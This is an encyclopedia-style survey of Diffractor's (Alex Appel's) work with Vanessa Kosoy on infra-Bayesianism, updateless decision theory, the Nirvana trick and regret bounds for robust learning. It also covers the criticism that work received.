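# Diffractor's writing on infra-Bayesianism, updateless decision theory and bargaining

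## Who Diffractor is and which problems the posts address

Diffractor is the forum name of Alex Appel, who writes mathematical posts about decision-making on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites concerned with rationality and AI safety. The posts address cases that textbook decision theory, the study of how an agent with goals should choose, handles poorly: the agent's model of the world leaves things out, someone else can predict the agent's choice, or the agent has to bargain with someone who might make threats. The best-known result is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice that Appel and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy began publishing in August 2020.

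Diffractor is the forum name of Alex Appel, and the two names appear separately in the literature. Daniel Filan, introducing Kosoy on his podcast AXRP (2021), named Appel as co-author of the infra-Bayesianism posts, which appear on the forums under the name Diffractor. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the full name Alexander Appel and an affiliation, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites both "Diffractor and Kosoy, 2020" and "Appel, 2020", so a reader could easily take them for different people.

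### The work in order

Diffractor's longer posts on LessWrong are grouped into four sequences. One of them, So You Want To Colonize The Universe, is unrelated to decision theory. Before 2020 Diffractor also wrote about updateless decision theory and logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

Infra-Bayesianism began in August 2020 with an introduction and two long technical posts, and continued into 2021 with work on the mathematical foundations. Kosoy and Appel also wrote *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which Kosoy discussed in AXRP's episode 14 (2022). The bargaining posts followed in 2022 and end with the ROSE value, a proposed rule for dividing gains. "Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization" came out in 2023. On 31 March 2024, Diffractor (2024) started a planned series of ten posts with *UDT1.01*. The series is about making updateless decision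 theory feasible for an agent with limited computing power, and Diffractor has published five of the posts.

The April 2025 paper with Kosoy brings part of infra-Bayesianism into mainstream learning theory and proves bounds on how much reward an agent loses while it learns. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems where the situation stays the same from round to round.

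### The 2020 sequence and how people learn from it now

The project started when Diffractor set out to gather Kosoy's scattered posts about "incomplete models" into one short post, according to the *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The mathematics did not work as it stood. Kosoy then found a more general object that included the earlier ideas as special cases, and after five months the short post had become a sequence.

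Diffractor says that Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Diffractor typed everything up and turned the proof sketches into full proofs, and that the sequence would not exist without both of them. Alex Mennen's comments on drafts made them much easier to follow, and two other forum members, Turntrout and John Maxwell, helped with the editing. Reference works such as nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* credit the theory to Kosoy and Appel jointly, which is fair for the project as a whole but doesn't show how unevenly the original ideas were split. This split applies only to the 2020 sequence, since the bargaining posts and UDT1.01 are Diffractor's own.

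Diffractor warned that each post relies on many new concepts that build on one another, and that nobody could get through the posts in one sitting. Diffractor invited readers with the right mathematical background to a group reading on the MIRIxDiscord chat server, partly hoping to find collaborators.

They have since stopped recommending the sequence to beginners. A note at the top of the introduction explains that the notation is obsolete and the exposition was never designed for teaching, although some of the results appear nowhere else. The note recommends Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part text that begins with the motivation, reviews ordinary reinforcement learning (the theory of agents that learn from rewards), and then introduces sets of probability distributions. The last part covers the puzzles about predictors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute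 (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment, commissioned the text, and Gelb continued it at CORAL.

Diffractor had tried to fix the problem earlier. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, from about the start of September 2022, is a problem sheet that leads readers to invent the basic theory themselves, modelled on an older set of fixed-point exercises. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen added definitions, commentary and proof sketches. Diffractor promised more sheets, whether or not they were polished. A "living textbook" was also planned, which would explain everything from scratch and be continually updated. When a reader asked for it, Diffractor pointed to the exercises as the better resource. As of May 2026, the contents page of *Infra-Bayesianism* lists one exercise sheet and no textbook.

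### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses about its environment, and revises those probabilities as it makes observations. If the prior gives the true environment any probability above zero, the problem is realizable, and the agent's predictions about what it will actually see are guaranteed to converge to the right ones. Otherwise, the problem is nonrealizable and this guarantee doesn't apply.

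How much damage this does depends on the case. In the first part of her text, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb considers an agent that watches coin flips and assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first. After *h* heads in *n* flips, the agent gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next flip. If the coin does have a fixed bias, this probability converges to that bias. If the flips alternate, it converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best approximation the hypotheses allow.

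Suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After seven flips the agent has seen five heads and gives heads a probability of 6/9, or two thirds, but the next eight flips are tails. It then gives tails a probability of 11/17, about 0.65, and the next sixteen flips are heads. Because the runs keep growing, the agent stays wrong for longer each time, no matter how much data it has seen.

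A richer prior doesn't avoid this, because the agent has to compute with its hypotheses. Each hypothesis must therefore be simpler than the agent, while the world contains the agent and much else. Kosoy said on AXRP that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", which they hold with probability one and which is false. Self-reference creates another problem, since an agent with a perfect forecast of its own next move could read the forecast and do the opposite. Appel and Kosoy argue, more practically, that any family of models broad enough to include an exact description of physical law would be intractably large.

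A reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner need not compute a hypothesis to learn that it is true. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns the size of either its largest group of mutually connected points or its largest group of mutually unconnected points. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks in general. But the learner can find out which function it is by asking about a network of *n* points in which every point connects to every other, because the first function returns *n* and the second returns 1. Another commenter granted this but thought it mattered little, finding it extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That is a judgement of plausibility rather than a theorem, but the objection does show that a hypothesis too complex to simulate can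 still be possible to learn.

Kosoy and Diffractor get around this problem by allowing a hypothesis to describe only part of a sequence. For example, "every other bit is 0" describes half of the bits and doesn't constrain the rest, which may be arbitrarily complicated. An agent can learn that this property holds, and exploit it, without ever modeling the whole sequence.

### Choosing without probabilities

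Silence about part of the world leaves the agent with Knightian uncertainty, that is, uncertainty between possibilities to which it assigns no probabilities. It can no longer average over everything, so it needs another rule for choosing. The posts use maximin: for each option, work out the expected value in every environment that the hypothesis allows, take the lowest, and pick the option whose lowest value is highest. In symbols, the agent picks the plan π that maximizes

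min over *e* in *B* of E[*U* | π, *e*],

where *B* is the set of allowed environments and *U* is the agent's utility. Diffractor calls the imagined adversary who picks the worst *e* Murphy. Murphy picks an environment, not an outcome. Ordinary chance within an environment still averages out in the usual way.

The idea of using sets of probabilities in place of single ones is older than these posts. *Imprecise Probabilities*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as having "a long pedigree", and Kosoy has described infra-Bayesianism as applying that tradition to reinforcement learning, with some generalization.

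Gelb gives an example in which the rule is useful. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of a yes. Omega, a very good predictor who knows the answers, asks one of them, and the other player may bet on the answer or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bet has no influence on the true answer and that Omega's choice of question is no evidence about whether he is right. He calculates that a bet is worth ½ × 1.10 − ½ × 1, or five cents, so he bets. But Omega predicts his answers and, whenever he would get at least one question wrong, asks one of those. Bob is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so on average he loses 47.5 cents a round (¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1).

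Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega selects the question. Her hypothesis is a set containing every way in which the selection might depend on the answers. For any bets she considers, some member of the set gives them a negative expected value. Declining is worth zero under every member, so she declines. If Omega were in fact choosing at random, she would be passing up five cents a round. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore keeps a prior over many such sets, so that it can learn that a more informative one holds.

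### Predictors, policies and Newcomb's problem

Omega has power over Bob because it knows how he would answer either question, so the difference between an action and a policy starts to matter. An action is a single move, while a policy specifies which action to take after every possible history of observations. Two available actions in each of four situations make sixteen policies. When the world responds only to actions, an agent can usually consider the situations one at a time. But a predictor may respond to any part of the policy, including what the agent would have done in a situation that never comes up.

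The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A highly accurate predictor has already predicted the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all this.

Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, recommends taking both boxes. The money is already in place, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take one box get $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for agents who take both. Taking one box does better on average as long as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the state of the world, recommends one box here,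 but Kosoy and others think it fails in different puzzles.

An agent using updateless decision theory, or UDT, follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. According to the Timelines site's *Timeline of decision theory*, the idea goes back to an August 2009 LessWrong post by Wei Dai, which did not yet use the name. UDT's most uncomfortable consequence appears in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov had introduced a few months earlier. In Kosoy's version, Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The puzzle is whether the agent should pay once the coin has landed heads.

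At that point, paying the $100 gains the agent nothing. Before the coin flip, however, the policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 100, or $499,950, and the policy of refusing had an expected value of zero. An updateless agent pays because it uses the observation "heads" to find which part of its plan applies, and still counts the branch where the coin landed tails. Many people find this absurd. Kosoy replies that an agent who refuses would gladly have committed to paying in advance if it could, and so depends on outside help to reach a result it wanted all along.

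### What a fixed-point theorem does

Another problem with prediction is that a correct forecast may not exist. Suppose Omega announces a probability *p* that the agent will take one box, and the agent, having heard it, takes one box with probability *f*(*p*). The announcement is accurate only if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a fixed point of *f*. A fixed-point theorem gives conditions under which such a point must exist. Here it is enough that *f* is continuous, because *f*(*p*) is at least *p* when *p* = 0 and at most *p* when *p* = 1, so the two must be equal for some *p* from 0 to 1. A contrarian with *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p* has a fixed point at one half. But if a contrarian always takes one box when *p* is below one half and both boxes otherwise, *f* drops from 1 to 0 at one half without ever equalling *p*, so no announcement can be accurate.

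Game theorists use the same kind of theorem to prove that at least one equilibrium exists, where every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. There may be several equilibria, and the theorem does not determine which one the players will reach. This causes difficulty when they have to agree on one.

### Three questions

Two of the three main questions in Diffractor's work are how an agent can learn when each of its hypotheses covers only part of the world, and how it should choose when others predict its policy. Infra-Bayesianism addresses the first by replacing ordinary probability distributions with infradistributions. Kosoy regards the second as a special case of the first, because an agent with a perfect model of its own predictor would also have a perfect model of itself. The Nirvana trick, which rewards the agent whenever a prediction about it fails, builds on that connection.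 UDT1.01 is an attempt to find an algorithm that could do something similar without requiring too much computation.

Diffractor also asks how agents should divide the gains from cooperation without rewarding threats. Here too, an agent's policy matters more than any single move. If an agent is known to give in to threats, others have a reason to make them, even though giving in to one threat may harm it less than resisting.

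## Infra-Bayesianism: deciding and updating with sets of probability distributions

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, to a first approximation, a set of probability distributions. For example, the hypothesis "every other bit is 0" is the set of all distributions over infinite bit sequences that make every second bit 0 with certainty. This set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, because mixing distributions that all make every second bit 0 gives another distribution that does the same.

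The agent values a bet by its expected payoff under the worst member of the set. A ticket that pays $1 if the second bit is 0 is worth $1, because that bit is 0 under every member. A ticket that pays $1 if the first bit is 0 is worth nothing, because that bit is 1 under some members. A ticket that pays $1 if the first bit is 1 is also worth nothing. But the two first-bit tickets together are worth $1, because one of them has to pay. No single probability distribution gives these values, because under a single distribution the values of the two tickets would add up to the value of the pair.

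### Why the agent can't update each distribution separately

Diffractor uses two small environments to show what goes wrong when an agent learns from an observation in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. In both, the agent sees a fair coin flip, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward. In COPY, the reward is 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands tails, the reward is 0.5 whatever the agent says. If it lands heads, saying "tails" earns 1 and saying "heads" earns 0. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

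| Says on heads | Says on tails | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Before the flip, the best policy is to say "tails" whatever happens. (The 2020 posts consider only policies without randomization. If Murphy can't foresee the random choice, an agent that says "heads" a quarter of the time after seeing heads can guarantee 0.625.)

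Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so Bayes' rule leaves the agent as unsure between them as before. In COPY, "heads" now earns 1 and "tails" earns 0, and in REVERSE HEADS the rewards are swapped. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent and may say "heads". Before the flip it was not indifferent, because saying "heads" here lowers the guaranteed value of the whole policy from 0.5 to 0.25, so the agent is dynamically inconsistent.

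The mistake is to forget the branch where the coin landed tails. An agent that says "tails" there gets ½ × 1 = 0.5 from that branch in COPY and ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Including these amounts, saying "heads" after the coin lands heads is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75 respectively. The worst case is therefore 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the flip.

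The amounts depend on the agent's policy. If it had planned to say "heads" after seeing tails, the other branch would contribute 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases would then be 0.25 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails", so the agent should say "heads". The agent's best choice after seeing heads therefore depends on what it would have done after seeing tails.

### Measures with added constants

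To keep track of the other branches, the theory replaces each distribution with a pair (*m*, *b*). Here *m* is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total weight need not be 1, and *b* is a constant that records the expected value secured outside the observed branch. If *f* assigns a payoff between 0 and 1 to every outcome, its value is

E(*f*) = min over (*m*, *b*) of [*m*(*f*) + *b*],

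where *m*(*f*) is the sum of the payoffs weighted by *m*. A plain set of distributions is the case where every *m* has a total weight of 1 and every *b* is 0.

An update has two steps. First, the agent cuts each *m* down to the outcomes that fit the observation, and adds to *b* whatever the discarded outcomes were worth. If *L* is 1 on the outcomes that fit and 0 on the rest, and *g* gives the payoffs on the rest, then

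(*m*, *b*) becomes (*mL*, *b* + *m*((1 − *L*)*g*)).

The agent doesn't scale each *m* back up to 1 separately, so an environment that gave the observation a low probability keeps a low weight. Separate Bayesian updates would erase this information.

The second step rescales the whole set at once. Under a probability distribution, the constant payoff 0 has a value of 0 and the constant payoff 1 has a value of 1, and the theory requires the same for the set. To get these values, the agent subtracts E(0) from every *b* and then divides every *m* and *b* by E(1) − E(0).

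In the coin example, the first step gives each environment a measure of total weight ½, with *b* = 0.5 for COPY and *b* = 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Then E(0) = 0.25 and E(1) = 0.75, so the agent subtracts 0.25 from each constant and doubles everything. The measures now have weight 1, and the constants are 0.5 and 0. Saying "heads" has value min(1 + 0.5, 0 + 0) = 0, and saying "tails" has value min(0 + 0.5, 1 + 0) = 0.5, so the agent says "tails", as planned.

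Both steps fit into one formula. Write *f*|*g* for the payoff that equals *f* where the observation holds and *g* elsewhere. The updated value of *f* is

[E(*f*|*g*) − E(0|*g*)] / [E(1|*g*) − E(0|*g*)].

With a single distribution, *g* cancels and the update is Bayes' rule, with the probability of the observation in the denominator. With several distributions, the update generally still depends on *g*, because different members of the set can be the worst for different payoffs. If Murphy can pick an environment in which nothing after the observation matters, the denominator is zero and the update is undefined, as Bayes' rule is for an event of probability zero.

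An infradistribution is a closed, convex, normalized set of such pairs that meets a few further technical conditions. One of these, upper-completeness, requires the set to include every pair that could be added without lowering the value of any payoff. This ensures that two hypotheses that assign the same value to every payoff are the same set. A computer doesn't have to store the whole set. The program by Aryal and colleagues stores only the corners of the set's lowest part, and updating never creates new corners.

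### The same object as an expectation function

An infradistribution can also be described without the set, using only the function E that assigns each payoff its value. This function is monotone, meaning that raising payoffs never lowers the value. It is also uniformly continuous, and it assigns the constant payoffs 0 and 1 the values 0 and 1. Finally, it is concave, meaning that the average of two bets is worth at least the average of their separate values. For example, each of the two tickets on the first bit is worth nothing, but half of each together is worth 50 cents. A duality theorem in the 2020 sequence shows that every function with these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution.

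Ordinary probability distributions are the case where E is linear, so the average of two bets is always worth exactly the average of their values. On this view, infra-Bayesianism replaces linear expectations with concave ones and keeps the rest, which is why so much of probability theory has a counterpart in it. For example, if the agent assigns prior weights to several infradistributions, a bet is worth the weighted average of its values under each. In terms of sets, Murphy picks the worst member of each hypothesis but can't change the weights between hypotheses.

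### What separates it from ordinary imprecise probability

Diffractor and Kosoy found much of the earlier work on imprecise probability only after working out their own version. Their version adds the constants to the convex sets used in that work. Even if an agent starts with a plain convex set, updating generally produces one that needs constants.

The update rule is less new than Diffractor first thought. Kosoy later acknowledged that *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) contains an equivalent rule, stated as a ranking of actions, without measures or constants. Kosoy considers the link to reinforcement learning the main novelty.

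Hanany and Klibanoff offer another solution from economics in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*. They keep Bayes' rule but apply it to only some of the distributions, selected according to the observation, the agent's preferences and the choice it faces. In the coin example, such a rule could drop COPY once the coin lands heads, which leaves REVERSE HEADS and makes "tails" the right answer. Hanany and Klibanoff describe their rules as the first to reconcile dynamic consistency with typical behaviour under ambiguity, the economists' term for Knightian uncertainty. They say their rules differ from Gilboa and Schmeidler's by depending on the agent's earlier choices. The infra-Bayesian rule also depends on those choices, through *g*, and it is dynamically consistent only if *g* correctly describes what the agent would have received in the other branches.

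### Uncertainty about the utility function

In *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, Diffractor applies the same idea to goals. An infrafunction is a convex set of utility functions, and the agent rates each random mixture of its options by its expected value under the worst function in the set. With a single utility function, a mixture can be optimal only if every option in it is optimal, so an agent that can rewrite itself has no reason to keep randomizing over inferior options. With an infrafunction, a mixture can be strictly better than any single option. The main example is quantilization, in which the agent samples from, for example, the top 1% of a reference distribution over actions instead of taking the best action. This is optimal if the agent knows only that its utility function's average error over the reference distribution is small. The error could be concentrated on whichever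 action looks best, so committing to one action is risky. Jessica Taylor and Kosoy had already proved this, and Diffractor's generalization covers a range of behaviours from quantilization to ordinary maximization. Infrafunctions also have a dynamically consistent update, which again depends on what the agent would do in other branches. One commenter liked the result but was uneasy that it makes randomness essential.

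### How much reward the agent loses while learning

A consistent update rule doesn't guarantee that the agent learns anything useful. Appel and Kosoy study learning in a setting with *T* rounds. In each round, the agent picks an action, observes an outcome and gets a reward between 0 and 1. A model gives each action a convex set of distributions over outcomes. Nature can use any distribution in that set, change it from round to round and react to what the agent did earlier. A model is true if nature always stays within its sets, so several models can be true at once, some more specific than others. In one of the paper's examples, fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the objects a household robot handles. But people may respond to how the robot treated them before, and only a set of distributions can describe their behaviour.

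The agent's regret for a model is *T* times the model's maximin value, minus the agent's expected total reward in the worst environment the model allows. A more common measure compares the agent with the best single action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid it because, in some problems of this kind, regret measured this way must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

The regret depends on a quantity they call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, adapted from work by Dylan Foster and colleagues on ordinary models. In each round, the agent has an estimate of how the world behaves. Some other models predict almost the same outcomes, so the agent's observations can barely tell them apart from the estimate. If one of those models promises much more reward than the agent is getting, the agent is losing reward without learning anything. The coefficient measures this loss when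 the agent chooses its actions as well as possible:

dec(ε) = min over *p* of max over μ of E[*V*(*M*) − *r*(*a*)], subject to E[*D*²(*a*, *M*)] ≤ ε².

Here *p* is the agent's distribution over actions *a*, and μ puts a total weight of at most 1 on the models *M*. *V*(*M*) is the model's maximin value, *r*(*a*) is the reward the estimate predicts, and *D* is the distance from the estimate's prediction to the model's set. The full coefficient takes the worst case over all estimates. The distance is one-sided. It is zero whenever the prediction lies inside the set, because a vague model can produce anything a more specific one can. The coefficient is "fuzzy" because a model somewhat too far from the estimate still counts, at reduced weight.

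An algorithm called Estimations to Decisions picks the *p* that solves this problem in each round. Its regret is at most

2*T* · dec(ε) + α + 2*T*δ, with ε = √(β/*T*),

where β limits the total inaccuracy of the estimates, α limits how far they overstate the reward, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. With ordinary models, accurate estimates can't be very over-optimistic, but here they can. Suppose a true model says that an arm of a slot machine pays at least 0.7 on average. If the arm pays 0.8 and the agent keeps predicting 0.9, the prediction is perfectly consistent with the model and still too high.

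For this reason, the estimator works like a prediction market, an idea partly inspired by logical inductors. Each model has a bettor that profits when the estimates fall outside that model's sets, and a pessimistic bettor profits when the estimates of reward are too high. The estimator sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can keep winning, because its wealth can't exceed that total. With a finite number of models |*H*|, β is at most ln(2|*H*|/δ), close to what Bayesian updating achieves for ordinary models, and α grows with √*T*.

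A second theorem gives a lower bound on regret. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below *T*^*q* for any *q* < 1. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and good enough estimates are available, Estimations to Decisions keeps regret below *T*^*q* for some *q* < 1. The upper and lower bounds give the same condition for learnability in this sense, but different rates. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the upper bound grows like *T*^(3/4) and the lower bound like *T*^(1/2), ignoring estimation error.

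The paper improves on earlier regret bounds in two special cases. For robust linear bandits, where a linear equation defines each action's set, the regret bound now grows with the dimension of the hypothesis space rather than its square. In the second case, the agent moves between *S* states with *A* available actions, in episodes of *H* steps. Over *T* episodes, the new bound is about √(*H*²*S*³*AT*), while the previous one was about *H*²(*SA*)^(1/3)*T*^(2/3). The new bound grows more slowly with *T* but faster with *S*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with rewards on the same scale, it becomes smaller than the old one only after about *S*⁷*A* episodes, or 20 million for ten states and two actions.

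The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √*T* in the second case. The paper uses only plain convex sets, without the constants that updating requires. Kosoy has said that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice than a good update rule, and that it is unclear which kinds of infradistribution the theory needs.

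### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An agent that always plans for the worst case might seem too cautious to achieve anything. One reader of the 2020 posts suggested also studying other decision rules, such as Leonid Hurwicz's, which weighs the best case against the worst, and Leonard Savage's, which minimizes the largest possible regret.

Part of the answer is that Murphy chooses only within each hypothesis. Suppose that under one hypothesis, a meteor may destroy everything whatever the agent does. The worst case is then the same for every policy, so this hypothesis adds the same amount to every policy's score and doesn't affect the choice. This works only if other hypotheses rule the meteor out. If all of them allow it, every policy has the same worst case and the agent has no basis for choosing.

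Diffractor also points out that the agent will do better than its guaranteed minimum when there is no real adversary. Appel and Kosoy make a stronger claim, that an agent with low regret on every model earns on average at least about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees. If a specific, favourable model is true and among the hypotheses, the agent learns to benefit from it.

If it isn't among them, caution can lead to much higher regret. Aryal and colleagues tested agents on two slot-machine arms that paid out 30% and 70% of the time. In risky worlds, the better arm could also lose the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, the same as for a Bayesian agent that knew the 99% figure. A Bayesian agent that put the risk at 1% had a median regret of 609.6, so worst-case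 choice can protect an agent from a badly wrong prior. But when 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. An agent would have the same regret of 39.6 if it chose the worse arm 99 times, losing 0.4 per pull.

### The 2023 review and other reactions

The most detailed criticism came in February 2023 from a mathematician who had spent a three-and-a-half-month fellowship on the theory. The reviewer mainly complained that the theory had many definitions and some conjectures but very few proven advantages over AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment. The reviewer thought this was understandable, since essentially only two people had worked on it for a few years, but advised newcomers to try their own approach before studying the sequence. Kosoy replied in the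 comments that algorithms with reasonably good regret bounds already existed for some natural classes of hypotheses, citing work by Tian and colleagues and a forthcoming paper on bandits. The 2025 paper improves on both, which weakens the objection, but its new results concern learning and don't test the more elaborate parts of the theory.

The reviewer considered traps, meaning mistakes that the agent can never undo, the most serious problem with AIXI. An agent can't learn which actions are fatal by trying them, but if it avoids every untried action, it never learns which ones are safe. Infra-Bayesianism wasn't designed to solve this problem, and the reviewer described Kosoy's plans for addressing it as unexplored ideas. The 2025 paper doesn't solve it either, because in its setting the agent can still earn a true model's maximin value in every new round, whatever it did before.

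The reviewer also doubted that a theory of ideal agents would help people align real AI systems, which would probably run on messy heuristics. The reviewer argued that knowing the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian choice would not have helped British generals predict Napoleon. As the reviewer understood it, Kosoy hopes either to build AI on understandable principles or to learn enough about deep learning to see how it approximates the ideal. The reviewer expected powerful AI to arrive before anyone could build it on such principles, and thought that even a very successful theory of deep learning would look very different from any idealized model.

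The reviewer's harshest criticism was of infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later extension in which the agent's goals concern which computations the universe runs. Its mathematics can't give any computation a negative value, so an agent would accept the torture of others in return for an ice cream. Kosoy agreed that this was a serious problem. The best defence the reviewer had heard was that the universe is probably finite, so suffering takes up space that could be used for something better. The reviewer found this unconvincing and considered infra-Bayesian physicalism a failed framework. The reviewer later argued that ordinary infra-Bayesianism has the same problem under one fairly natural assumption.

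Many readers didn't get far enough into the sequence to raise objections. According to the review, Kosoy thought that only three people fully understood it. One forum member gave up after four posts and, after returning to them, still couldn't say in words what an inframeasure was. The same reader thought the work might be as important as causal graphs and, if so, expected it to take decades to become widely known.

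## Updateless decision theory: the Nirvana trick, UDT1.01 and logical inductors

The environments in an infra-Bayesian hypothesis respond to what the agent does, but a predictor responds to what the agent would do. Diffractor has worked on two ways of handling predictors. In the Nirvana trick, from the 2020 sequence with Kosoy, Murphy acts as the predictor. In the 2024 UDT1.01 sequence, Diffractor instead looks for an algorithm that estimates how a choice in one situation affects the others.

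### Newcomb's problem with Murphy as the predictor

Murphy knows the agent's policy before picking an environment, so the policy can influence which environment Murphy picks. Diffractor uses this by writing one ordinary environment for each policy that the predictor might expect. If the agent departs from the expected policy, it enters Nirvana, a state of maximal or infinite reward. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so it avoids any environment in which the predictor is wrong.

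| Agent takes | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The maximin rule therefore recommends taking one box, even though the contents of the boxes are fixed within each environment.

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected that this looks like evidential decision theory with zero credence in wrong predictions. The two agree in Newcomb's problem but differ in a puzzle called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner $10,000. Omega sends a letter only if either the house has termites or the owner will respond by paying Omega $100, but not both. An evidential reasoner who receives the letter pays, because paying is strong evidence that there are no termites. But owners who would pay lose $199 on average,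 compared with $100 for owners who would refuse. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, because it compares whole policies before any letter arrives. An evidential reasoner who chose a policy in advance would refuse too, so the difference here comes from choosing in advance rather than from Nirvana.

An agent that assumes the best case, rather than the worst, can use a mirror image of the trick in which wrong predictions are infinitely bad. One-boxing then has a best case of $1,000,000 and two-boxing a best case of $1,000, so the agent still takes one box. The reward for a wrong prediction has to match the agent's decision rule. If a worst-case agent used the infinite penalty, Murphy would always mispredict, and every policy would look equally bad. The separate argument for worst-case choice is that it gives the agent a guaranteed minimum.

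### Belief functions

A belief function takes a policy and returns the set of probability distributions over histories that could result from it. (In the full theory, the set contains measures with added constants.) Diffractor prefers belief functions to sets of environments because two different sets of environments can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose the agent picks 0 or 1, and then the world shows 0 or 1. If one environment always shows 0 and another always shows 1, Murphy can already answer either action with either result. Adding a third environment that copies the agent's action therefore doesn't change the belief function.

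Diffractor calls a belief function causal if a set of ordinary environments can produce it, and acausal if the results may depend on the policy in any way. Pseudocausal belief functions fall between these, because the policy matters only by making some histories impossible. In the pseudocausal case, Murphy picks a distribution over complete histories, including the agent's own actions, and an agent that acts differently wins outright. *Proofs Theorems 6-8, Propositions 2, 3* shows that adding a Nirvana state turns a pseudocausal belief function into a causal one.

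### How large the reward has to be

According to Diffractor, infinite reward can capture any problem in which the world responds to the agent's policy, but it is somewhat ugly mathematically. The alternative is to give the agent the maximum reward of 1 in every round from then on. This is more elegant and closer to learning theory, but it covers fewer problems.

The Nirvana trick works in counterfactual mugging with a finite reward. Suppose Nirvana is worth $1,000,000, the most that Omega ever pays. If the agent would pay the $100 and Murphy picks the environment where Omega predicts a refusal, the agent enters Nirvana when Omega asks for the money, because paying contradicts the prediction. It gets nothing if the coin lands the other way, so its average is $500,000. With a correct prediction its average is $499,950, which is $50 lower, so Murphy prefers the correct prediction. A policy of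 refusing has a worst case of zero, so the agent pays.

The finite reward fails in transparent Newcomb, a variant in which the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the small box when it sees the large one full. Murphy can wrongly predict that the agent will take both, which leaves the large box empty. The prediction is then never tested, so the mistake never triggers Nirvana. If the predictor also fills the box by accident one time in a million, an infinite reward deters Murphy, because even this small chance of exposing a wrong prediction makes the agent's average reward infinite. A reward of $1,001,000 adds only about one dollar to the average, so Murphy still mispredicts. If the game repeats for long enough, however, an accident will almost certainly expose a persistent error, and maximal reward from then on can be enough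 to deter Murphy.

A drawback of infinite reward is that it makes any random mixture of one-boxing and two-boxing look infinitely good. If the agent takes one box with 99% probability, either prediction has some chance of being wrong, so Murphy can't avoid giving it an infinite expected reward. This is why the 2020 posts allow only deterministic policies. Diffractor's other reason is that a randomized policy assumes a source of random bits that nothing else in the world can read or influence. In the posts, an agent that wants to randomize has to use a random number generator in its environment, which may be biased, insecure or missing.

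### Deriving the trick from the update rule

In a later review of the 2020 introduction, Diffractor wrote that the trick had once seemed a "weird hack that happens to work". A post from April 2021 derives it. The agent starts with a set of distributions over complete histories, which include its own actions, and updates on taking a particular action to see what would follow. An infra-Bayesian update needs a payoff for the histories it rules out. For an ordinary observation, this is whatever the agent would have received in the other branches. But once an agent has chosen an action, it no longer cares what would have happened if it had acted otherwise, so the payoff must be set another way.

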